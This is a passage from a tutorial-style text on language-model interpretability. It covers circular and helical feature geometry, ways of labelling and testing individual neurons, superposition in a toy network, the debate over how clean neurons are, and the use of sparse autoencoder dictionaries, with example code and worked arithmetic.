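For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the whole activation, and nine principal components recovered less. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. The same control is useful for any fitted shape. For multiplication and division, the principal components did better than the helix, so the helix leaves out something the model uses for those tasks.

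Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by rotation. On the circle of period 10, for example, 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. These angles sum to 432°, which is 72° past a full turn and the position of 2, the last digit of 12. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into the answer. But the researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles, so rotation remains a hypothesis about that step.

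Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found, in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, that Llama 3.1 8B adds months using the same circles of period 2, 5 and 10 as in ordinary addition, rather than the rotation of period 12 one might expect. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation into an addition prompt, the model answered with the ordinary sum, such as 14, or with that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month.

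The sum depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Circles of months and days are present at the tokens where the prompt names them, but at the last token they can't be reliably detected until layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum.

This is compatible with the earlier interventions on the circle of days, because moving Monday to Wednesday's position changes the input to the calculation, whatever the calculation is.

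### Between two days

A plotted circle also suggests that the points between Monday and Tuesday mean something, perhaps Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that steering should follow the curve on which a model's activations lie. When they steered along a curve fitted through the days, the model's output changed smoothly.

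Gupta and colleagues dispute that the circle represents time continuously. Changing the time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much as the time of day did. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large step in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

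They also found that the output changes smoothly only when they steer at a late layer. At layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly between days, as it would with seven separate states. Days are discrete, so this may not apply to colours or other continuous properties.

A character count is closer to a continuous variable than a day or month is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads then twist the curve to estimate how much room is left on the line. The researchers confirmed this with interventions and found character sequences that disrupt the count.

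### One direction per feature

These results are evidence against the strong claim that every feature is a single direction, but not against the separate claim that features combine by addition. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a plane, where a linear probe with two outputs can read it.

A circle's two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, depend on each other, and neither means much alone. A defender of the single-direction claim could still always describe the circle as two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues therefore count a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into independent parts or parts that never occur together. Unlike a circle's coordinates, latitude and longitude could be independent in this way.

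Someone defending the view that each feature is a single direction could better reply that the weekdays are seven separate features whose directions happen to lie in a plane. Gupta and colleagues found that when a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation mostly moved inwards along one day's direction instead of around the circle, as if that day's feature had weakened. It is also unclear how common circles are, since Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret.

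The shape affects experiments whichever description is right. On a regular circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point 154° apart, so a steering vector for "one day later" made from the first pair would push Thursday almost directly away from Friday. A linear probe trained to predict day numbers from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday) has to give those two neighbours the most distant values. Training it to predict the cosine and sine of each day's angle avoids this problem.

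## Inspecting single neurons

Most of the experiments so far start with a named property, such as truth or the day of the week. You can also start with a neuron, find out which texts make it fire, and only then name a property. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons to choose from, with 3,072 in each of its 12 layers.

### From examples to a tested label

The first thing you need is a varied corpus, for instance 2,000 passages of 100 tokens from encyclopedias, novels, code, chat logs and several languages. Saving one neuron's activation on all 200,000 tokens takes less than 1 MB, whereas saving a whole layer of neurons would take about 2.5 GB. With the passages in the list `texts`, the code is:

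```python
import random

name, neuron = "blocks.6.mlp.hook_post", 1234
rows = []
for text in texts:
    _, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
    tokens = model.to_str_tokens(text)
    for t, a in enumerate(cache[name][0, :, neuron].tolist()):
        if t > 0:                                   # skip the start token
            rows.append((a, "".join(tokens[max(1, t - 15):t + 1])))

rows.sort(reverse=True)
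high = rows[0][0]
for top in (1.0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25):
    band = [r for r in rows if (top - 0.25) * high < r[0] <= top * high]
    print(top, len(band), random.sample(band, min(10, len(band))))
print("lowest", rows[-10:])
```

Each printed excerpt ends at the token where the code measured the activation. The excerpts at the top of the list are called maximum activating examples, and many people read only those. Here are some made-up counts for a neuron whose highest activation is 8:

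| Activation | Tokens | In French | In Spanish or Italian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 50 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | 400 | 300 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 to 4 | 3,000 | 900 | 1,200 | 900 |

Only 36% of the tokens with an activation above 2 are in French, even though the top range suggests a French neuron. The top range accounts for only about 3% of the total activation in the table. Because the MLP scales the neuron's output vector by its activation, most of what this neuron adds to the residual stream comes from the lower ranges.

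The next step is to write a one-sentence hypothesis specific enough for a test to disprove, such as "fires on text in a Romance language, most strongly on French". You then write new texts that distinguish it from other explanations and note the activations you expect before running the model. French sentences without accents and Portuguese sentences with many accents would separate "Romance language" from "accented letters", and English sentences about Paris would test whether the topic matters. The hypothesis is scored by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

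Finally, you ablate the neuron by setting its activation to its average value and measure the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If the loss rises by 0.05 on French and by 0.001 on English, the neuron helps the model predict French. Ablating another neuron in the same layer with similar activations is a good control. If the loss doesn't change, the label may still correctly describe when the neuron fires, since other neurons may serve the same function.

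### The same neuron on another dataset

Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a varied corpus matters as much as reading the lower ranges. They searched several datasets for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an older language model. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious pattern, but its top sentences from another dataset often shared a different, equally obvious one. They traced this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

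A neuron that adds two features can appear to represent a different single feature in each dataset. If its activation is the strength of "French" plus the strength of "legal language", it will look like a French neuron in a collection of novels in ten languages and like a legal neuron in a collection of English court rulings. Both sets of examples do activate the neuron, but French contracts would activate it more than anything in either collection, and neither collection contains any.

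A neuron's top examples are worth listing separately for each source in the corpus. A label that fits the examples from Wikipedia but not those from chat logs needs revising.

### Automated labelling

Reading examples by hand takes several minutes per neuron. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 read excerpts with the neuron's activation marked on each token and wrote a short explanation. In a separate call, it received only the explanation and some text, and predicted the activation on every token. The explanation's score is essentially the correlation between these simulated activations and the real ones, measured on a mix of the neuron's top examples and random excerpts.

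Explanations for more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but most explanations scored poorly. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites 5,203 neurons (1.7% of the total) whose explanations captured more than half of the variance in their activations. Capturing half of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71.

A low score may mean that the neuron responds to several unrelated things, that it responds to one thing GPT-4 failed to name, or that GPT-4 explained the neuron well but simulated it badly. A high score can also overstate how well the explanation fits. Most random excerpts are easy to reject, so the explanation "French" would score well even for a neuron that fires only on French legal text. Adding French novels to the test excerpts would show that the explanation is too broad.

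*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single labelling pass can't describe a neuron that responds to several distinct concepts, and proposes using several cooperating agents instead. On a small scale, you can approximate this by sorting the examples into groups and then labelling each group.

### Searching for a neuron that fits a property

You can also start with a property and test whether one neuron is enough to detect it. A sparse probe is a linear probe that can use only *k* neurons. A simple way to build one is to rank a layer's neurons by the difference between their average activations on inputs with and without the property, keep the top *k*, and train a logistic regression on those. If *k* = 1 gives nearly the same test accuracy as using every neuron in the layer, a single neuron holds most of the information about the property that a linear probe can use.

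In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that represent any of more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to respond to only one context, such as French text or a particular programming language. In the early layers, the models represented many compound words, such as "social security", through combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases.

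A made-up case shows how such a combination can be precise when its parts aren't:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| magnetic field | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| prime minister | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A later neuron that fires only when the sum of A's and B's activations is above 1.5 detects only "social security", though the top examples for either A or B would be a puzzling mixture. Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, though not for every property. Some neurons in small models seemed to split into more specific ones in larger models.

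A sparse probe can still mislead, because a neuron that separates French from English may also respond to many things that weren't in the probe's dataset. You can check for this by looking at the neuron's activations on a varied corpus.

### Superposition in a toy network

We would expect superposition to produce combinations like A and B. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in 2022 with an experiment small enough to repeat in a few minutes.

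The input *x* is a list of *n* made-up features. Each one is 0 with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into *m* < *n* numbers and tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b),\qquad \text{loss}=\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

The importance $I_i$ is the weight of feature *i*'s error in the loss. Column *i* of *W* is the direction that represents feature *i* in the network.

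```python
torch.set_grad_enabled(True)      # the patching code switched this off

def train(sparsity, n=5, m=2, steps=10_000):
    W = torch.nn.Parameter(0.1 * torch.randn(m, n))
    b = torch.nn.Parameter(torch.zeros(n))
    importance = torch.tensor([0.9 ** i for i in range(n)])
    opt = torch.optim.Adam([W, b], lr=1e-3)
    for _ in range(steps):
        x = torch.rand(1024, n) * (torch.rand(1024, n) > sparsity)
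        loss = (importance * (x - torch.relu(x @ W.T @ W + b)) ** 2).mean()
        opt.zero_grad(); loss.backward(); opt.step()
    return loss.item(), W.detach().T       # one row per feature

for s in (0.0, 0.8, 0.9):
    print(s, train(s))
```

With five features and two dimensions, the published result depends on the sparsity. At 0% sparsity, the network represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. At 80%, it keeps four features, in two pairs that point in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon. Your plot may be rotated, since only the angles between features matter. Training sometimes gets stuck in a worse arrangement, so it's best to run each setting a few times and keep the result with the lowest loss.

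The pentagon works because the ReLU can remove small errors. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If only the "dog" feature is on, with strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31, and the other two have readings of −0.81. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours down to zero, and the ReLU removes the negative values. Only "dog" remains, at 0.69, and slightly longer vectors would bring it back to 1. Without the ReLU, the errors would stay, and the best the network could do is keep the two most important features.

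The scheme fails when two features occur together. Suppose "dog", "apple" and "heart" are three consecutive corners of the pentagon, and "dog" and "heart" are both on. Each of those two gets a value of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias cancels, while "apple" gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. The output therefore shows "apple", which is absent, and omits the two features that are present. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of this research, uses the same three words to describe this confusion.

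Sparsity determines how often features are active together. At 50% sparsity, when one feature is active, at least one of the other four is also active 94% of the time. This falls to 34% at 90% sparsity and 4% at 99% sparsity.

The model applies no nonlinear function directly to the two numbers in *h*, so they are more like a residual stream than like neurons. In a second version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, the hidden units went from representing one feature each to representing several as the features became sparser. Both versions show that training can produce superposition when features are sparse, but they don't show how much superposition a real language model contains.

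### Are the neurons already clean?

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the answer is very little. He had helped write the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons well known and the 2023 study that labelled GPT-2 XL's neurons. According to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), the essay appeared on Goodfire's site on 15 October 2026, and in it he promised a technical paper detailing the language-model experiments.

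The essay begins with a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which can be used to predict what else it responds to. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that round shapes inhibit it, and that a revision of 30 October clarified that it still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

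A comment under *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes how a neuron that tracks one concept can seem to track several. Someone who has never heard of entropy finds a neuron that fires more when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. Both changes raise entropy, but the person concludes that the neuron is polysemantic.

For language models, Cammarata's main explanation is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and picks up related ones during training. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes the essay's example of a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Another neuron fired on "pr", on some Bengali, and on strings of Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) that turned out to encode "pr" words. Superposition would group unrelated things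 because they rarely occur together, while recursive generalisation groups things that the network treats as similar.

In the essay, Cammarata judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

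A pole is one side of a neuron's range, positive or negative. GPT-2's neurons can't go below about −0.17, so their negative side matters little. In Qwen and Llama models, a neuron's activation depends on two dot products with the normalised stream *h*:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)$$

where *g* and *u* are learned vectors and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU (Gemma models use a similar function, GELU, in its place). The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly negative, in which case the MLP subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. A neuron that goes up on French and down on computer code has two clean poles, but anyone counting whole neurons would say it has two meanings.

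### Why 1.7% and 90% don't compare

The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects both a change of model and a switch from counting neurons to counting poles. The 70% figure is more comparable to the 2023 result because it counts neurons in the same model, and its sampling error is only about 2 percentage points for 500 neurons. But in 2023 an explanation had to predict more than half of the variance in a neuron's activation, whereas in the new audit the neuron had to have one main meaning.

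A neuron can pass the second test and fail the first. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the 1% of tokens that are about bargains, 1 on another 40% for assorted reasons, and 0 on the rest. The label "bargains" predicts every strong activation. But its correlation with the neuron's activation over all tokens is only about 0.68, so it explains 47% of the variance and the neuron would just miss the 2023 cut-off.

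Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, raised a similar objection. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he finds the work interesting but thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". thezvi likewise calls it a solid contribution that is overstated in places.

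Part of the disagreement is about words. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, lists five criteria that researchers use for a unit with a single meaning and argues that the same unit can pass one and fail another. Each of them suggests a different experiment on the "iy" neuron:

| Criterion | What to check on the "iy" neuron |
|---|---|
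| It fires on a coherent set of inputs | Do the examples from all ranges belong together? |
| It reliably detects a concept | Does it fire on nearly every new text with "diy" or "do it yourself"? |
| It has a short description | Does a one-sentence label predict its activations? |
| It plays a single causal role | Does ablating it have the same kind of effect after "iy" as after "do it yourself"? |
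| It can't be split further | Can one separate "iy" from "do it yourself" in the activations? |

Cammarata's examples mostly concern the first and third criteria. The last criterion is addressed by a 2024 study of early vision layers, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, in which sparse autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into parts with more specific meanings. This doesn't refute Cammarata, because a general concept can also have parts.

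Cammarata's figures suggest that someone with modern tools can find a sensible main description for most neurons, which is a real change from 2023. They don't yet show how much of a neuron's behaviour such a description leaves out. The essay presents the audit as preliminary and the general claim as a working hypothesis. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, warns that he may be wrong, or may be right about the finding but wrong about what it means.

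### Neurons in combination

Nanda's second worry would remain even if every neuron had a clear label. He doubts that partial explanations of what neurons do can guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron that detects pointed objects and contributes to a dangerous plan only when it fires together with a neuron that detects socks. Labelling the two neurons separately wouldn't reveal their combined role.

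Researchers have begun to trace circuits made of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, scored neurons with a derivative-based method much like attribution patching. About a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, the task of choosing between "has" and "have". When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons encoded steps such as identifying the state, and steering those groups changed the answer. Another such circuit consists of 28 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to add both numbers and months.

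These circuits give some support for studying neurons directly, without first training a dictionary of latents to replace them. But a circuit can consist of few neurons even if each one serves other functions on other texts, so the results don't settle whether each neuron has a single meaning.

Changing a single neuron can also visibly affect a model's output. The website *Neuron Persona Library* shows how a model answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed up and then down. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (3.9%) described the speaker as someone or something other than an AI. As with any steering, a neuron may have this effect only at values it never reaches on ordinary text, so it helps to check its normal range before naming it after a persona.

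### Testing the claim on fifty neurons

A newcomer can test whether a neuron could fail the "one main job" standard, although they can't audit Qwen3-32B. People and language models are good at finding a common theme in almost anything, so the experiment needs fake neurons as a null baseline.

The experimenter chooses 50 neurons at random from a middle layer of GPT-2 small and collects examples from all ranges of their activation. To make a fake neuron, the experimenter mixes equal numbers of examples from two other randomly chosen neurons. The experimenter then gives a language model half of each set, without revealing which sets are fake, and asks for one concept in one sentence. The instructions should forbid lists joined by "and" or "or", since a description like "French text or cooking" would fit a fake neuron perfectly.

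The next step is to test each label on excerpts that the labeller wasn't given. In a separate call, a language model is given the label and classifies 20 excerpts, one at a time, as fitting it or not. Ten come from the rest of the set, and ten come from texts on similar topics where the neuron is inactive (for a fake neuron, where both of its source neurons are inactive). A label passes if at least 15 classifications are correct. Random guessing would reach that score only about 2% of the time.

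If 70% of the real neurons pass and 10% of the fakes do, most of the real neurons have something in common that two random neurons don't. If 60% of the fakes pass too, the standard is so loose that 70% means little. With 50 real neurons and 50 fakes, the standard error of the difference is nearly 10 percentage points, so the 60-point gap in the first case would be clear, but the 10-point gap in the second could easily be chance. For Qwen3-1.7B, you can run the same test on poles by treating positive and negative activations as separate sets.

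An experimenter can test the claim about recursive generalisation with Pythia's training snapshots, because a neuron keeps its place in the layer throughout training. The experimenter picks a neuron in the finished model that responds to several things, records which is the core and which are offshoots, and then measures the neuron's response to each at 20 snapshots. If the neuron grew as Cammarata describes, the core should appear first, then the closest offshoots, then the more distant ones. If unrelated meanings appear in no particular order, that would count against his explanation for that neuron, even if a single label fits the finished version well.

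## Inspecting sparse autoencoder latents and attribution graphs

If a model stores features in superposition, many of its features have directions that match no single neuron. Researchers look for these directions by training a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's saved activations. The SAE learns a dictionary of directions, one for each latent, and you can inspect a latent much as you would a neuron.

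### Encoding a vector by hand

The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list *f* of latent activations, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of *x*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write the two steps as

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. The function σ is JumpReLU, which keeps a value if it is above that latent's learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises

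$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert f\rVert_0$, usually called L0, is the number of latents that aren't zero.

This example uses a dictionary of three latents for activations of two numbers. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, with no biases and a threshold of 0.2 for each latent. The activation is (2.3, 1.9).

| Latent | Direction | Dot product | After the threshold |
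|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Plural subject | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.14 | 0 |
| Legal text | (0, −1) | −1.9 | 0 |

Only the French latent is active. The decoder returns 2.98 × (0.8, 0.6) ≈ (2.38, 1.79), and the squared error is about 0.02. If λ is 0.05, the loss is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. Keeping the plural latent at 0.14 would make the reconstruction perfect but raise the loss to 0.10, so training favours leaving it off. On the activation (1.8, 2.6), the plural latent has a strength of 1. Dropping it would add 1 to the squared error and reduce the sparsity penalty by only 0.05, so it stays on.

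Other SAEs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* highest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) penalised the sum of the latent activations instead of their number. For a feature of strength *s*, training then minimises (*s* − *f*)² + λ*f*, where *f* is the latent's activation and λ is the penalty weight, which gives *f* = *s* − λ/2. The penalty therefore makes every active latent slightly too weak, which is one reason researchers later switched to the other two rules.

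### From a prompt to a tested latent

Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small are a convenient place to start because the model runs on a laptop. Each has 24,576 latents for a stream of 768 numbers. Bloom trained them on activations from the older TransformerLens loading command, so the model has to be in compatibility mode:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
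sae = SAE.from_pretrained("gpt2-small-res-jb", "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre", device="cpu")

prompt = "The ranch lies two hours west of Houston"
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)
x = cache["blocks.8.hook_in"]
f = sae.encode(x)
for t, token in enumerate(model.to_str_tokens(prompt)):
    if t > 0:                                    # skip the start token
        values, ids = f[0, t].topk(5)
        print(token, list(zip(ids.tolist(), values.tolist())))

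error = (x - sae.decode(f))[0, 1:].pow(2).sum()
print(error / (x[0, 1:] - x[0, 1:].mean(0)).pow(2).sum())
```

The loop prints the indices of the five strongest latents at each token. The last line roughly estimates the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. If it is close to or above 1, the SAE and the activations probably don't match. The usual causes are the wrong layer, the wrong hook or missing preprocessing. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs expect activations with the mean subtracted and the length normalised, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

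The next step is to look up a latent's number on Neuronpedia, which shows its top examples and the output tokens it promotes. As with neurons, the examples should come from all ranges of activation. To look for a particular property instead, you can encode two contrasting sets of texts and rank the latents by the difference in their average activation between the two sets.

Suppose the strongest latent on "Houston" has top examples about Dallas, Texan politics and cattle. Before running any new text, write down what each possible label predicts:

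| New text, with the token to check last | "Texas" | "US states" | "Ranching" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software company moved to Austin | fires | silent | silent |
| The senator flew home to Ohio | silent | fires | silent |
| The sheep farmer in Wales sold his cattle | silent | silent | fires |
| The guitarist thanked his manager, Austin | silent | silent | silent |

The last row is a near miss, where the word fits the label but its meaning doesn't. If the latent fires there too, it may detect only the token "Austin". Ten texts per row would be enough to tell these labels apart.

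To find out whether the model uses the latent, you can set its activation to a chosen value α. Simply passing the stream through the SAE would also introduce reconstruction errors, which could change the output by themselves. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow earlier work in computing the error $e = x-\hat x$ first and adding it back after the edit. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the edited latent cancels, and the update becomes

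$$x' = x+(\alpha-f_i)\,d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the latent's current activation and $d_i$ its direction. Setting α = 0 ablates the latent, and a value above its normal range amplifies it.

```python
latent, alpha = 1234, 0.0

def clamp(act, hook):
    act = act.clone()
    change = (alpha - sae.encode(act)[..., latent, None]) * sae.W_dec[latent]
    act[:, 1:] += change[:, 1:]
    return act

logits = model.run_with_hooks(prompt, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.8.hook_in", clamp)])
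```

This hook is for scoring a whole prompt, and it needs the same correction as the steering hook when used on generated text. Ablating a latent is a weaker intervention than removing its direction. If the stream's component along $d_i$ is 5 but the encoder gives the latent an activation of 3, ablation leaves a component of 2. A good control is to ablate another latent with a similar activation on the same token.

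### Which dictionary to load

Most people now start from dictionaries that someone else has trained. Google released the first Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 in 2024. Its successor covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, in both base and chat versions. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released dictionaries for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, two of which are mixture-of-experts models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a set for the chat versions of Qwen3, trained on public data, and compares it with the main alternatives:

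| Release | Models | Parts of each layer | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | TopK |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Stream only | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct set | Qwen3, chat versions | Stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU |

For Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen-Scope has about 32,000 latents at each of the 28 layers, with either 50 or 100 active per token. These latents come from the base model, so they may fit the chat version less well. Only Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 come from a chat model. Neuronpedia also hosts SAEs for Gemma 4, OLMo 3, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss, but not every page has all the tools. For example, visitors can browse the Qwen-Scope latents for Qwen3.5 9B but can't run new text through that model (Neuronpedia,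 2026).

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual stream SAEs at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model for finding latents related to a behaviour. It suggests a width of 262,000 latents and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes. The page for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists the SAEs at these four depths in a separate folder from `resid_post_all`, which covers every layer but has fewer settings.

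A width of 262,000 can be impractical. Gemma 3 270M has a residual stream of 640 numbers, so the encoder and decoder for one layer need 2 × 640 × 262,144 ≈ 336 million weights, more than the model's own 270 million. At a width of 16,000 they need about 21 million, and this smaller dictionary is enough for learning the procedure.

A higher L0 improves the reconstruction but leaves more latents to read on each token. For one 16,000-latent SAE at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured an L0 of 38 and 22.6% of the variance unexplained. A version with twice the L0 (76) left 18.6% unexplained, only four percentage points less. The "canonical" Gemma Scope versions in SAELens have an average L0 close to 100, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), so a list of the five strongest latents omits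 most of the active ones.

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope left start tokens out of training, and Qwen-Scope filtered out activation vectors with extreme lengths, which often occur at the first token. Latents that fire at position 0 are therefore best ignored.

### From one layer to large models

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion saved activations and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. One latent fired on Arabic script, whereas the most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Replacing the MLP's activations with their reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's reduction in loss.

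Before turning to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers tried to train models whose neurons each had one meaning. This failed because training can favor neurons with several meanings even without superposition. Suppose four equally common contexts each call for a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model can predict that token perfectly but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. An SAE doesn't face this incentive because it learns to reconstruct activations instead of predicting tokens.

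In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training SAEs with up to 34 million latents. One latent activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on images of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When they clamped this latent to ten times its maximum activation, the model wrote that it was the bridge. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, so the number of latents overstates how many features were found. In the same year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. Passing the activations through that SAE made GPT-4's predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

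That last figure helps in interpreting an SAE's high "loss recovered" score. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.4 with the reconstruction and 11.0 with the layer's activations set to zero. The SAE recovers 95% of the loss, but only because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. The remaining increase of 0.4 could be as large as the gap between a good model and a much smaller one.

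The newer Qwen dictionaries contain latents with practical uses. In one example from the Qwen Team, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by activation on the faulty response and found a strongly active one for Chinese text, number 6159. Suppressing it produced an English answer. Amplifying another latent turned a modern Chinese story into classical Chinese. These are single demonstrations, and the first doesn't explain why the model switched languages, because Chinese text would activate a Chinese latent whatever the cause.

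### Splitting, absorption and seeds

The number and meaning of the latents depend on the dictionary's size, so each latent may not match one feature of the model. Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for Base64 text in their dictionary of 512 latents. With 4,096, it had split into three. One fired mainly on digits, another on letters, and the third on Base64 that encodes ordinary text. Neither dictionary is wrong, but a count of three Base64 features describes the larger dictionary rather than the model alone.

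Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0), "dog" has the direction (0, 1), and the model represents the token "dog" as (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent for each direction needs two active latents to reconstruct "dog". If the dog latent points along (1, 1) instead, one is enough, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The animal latent must then stay off on dogs, but it still fires on cats, horses and snakes, so anyone reading its examples would call it "animal" without noticing the exception.

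Chanin and colleagues described this effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using latents for a word's first letter. One latent fired on most tokens that begin with "s" but not on "short", which had its own latent that also represented the starting letter. They found that changing the SAE's width or sparsity didn't solve the problem. A latent is therefore a risky detector even if every example fits its label. One way to check for absorption is to list thirty typical members of the category and see which ones the latent doesn't fire on.

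Gemma Scope 2 was trained with a Matryoshka loss, which helps reduce absorption. This loss requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest, so a general latent like "animal" has to work without relying on a more specific one for dogs later in the dictionary.

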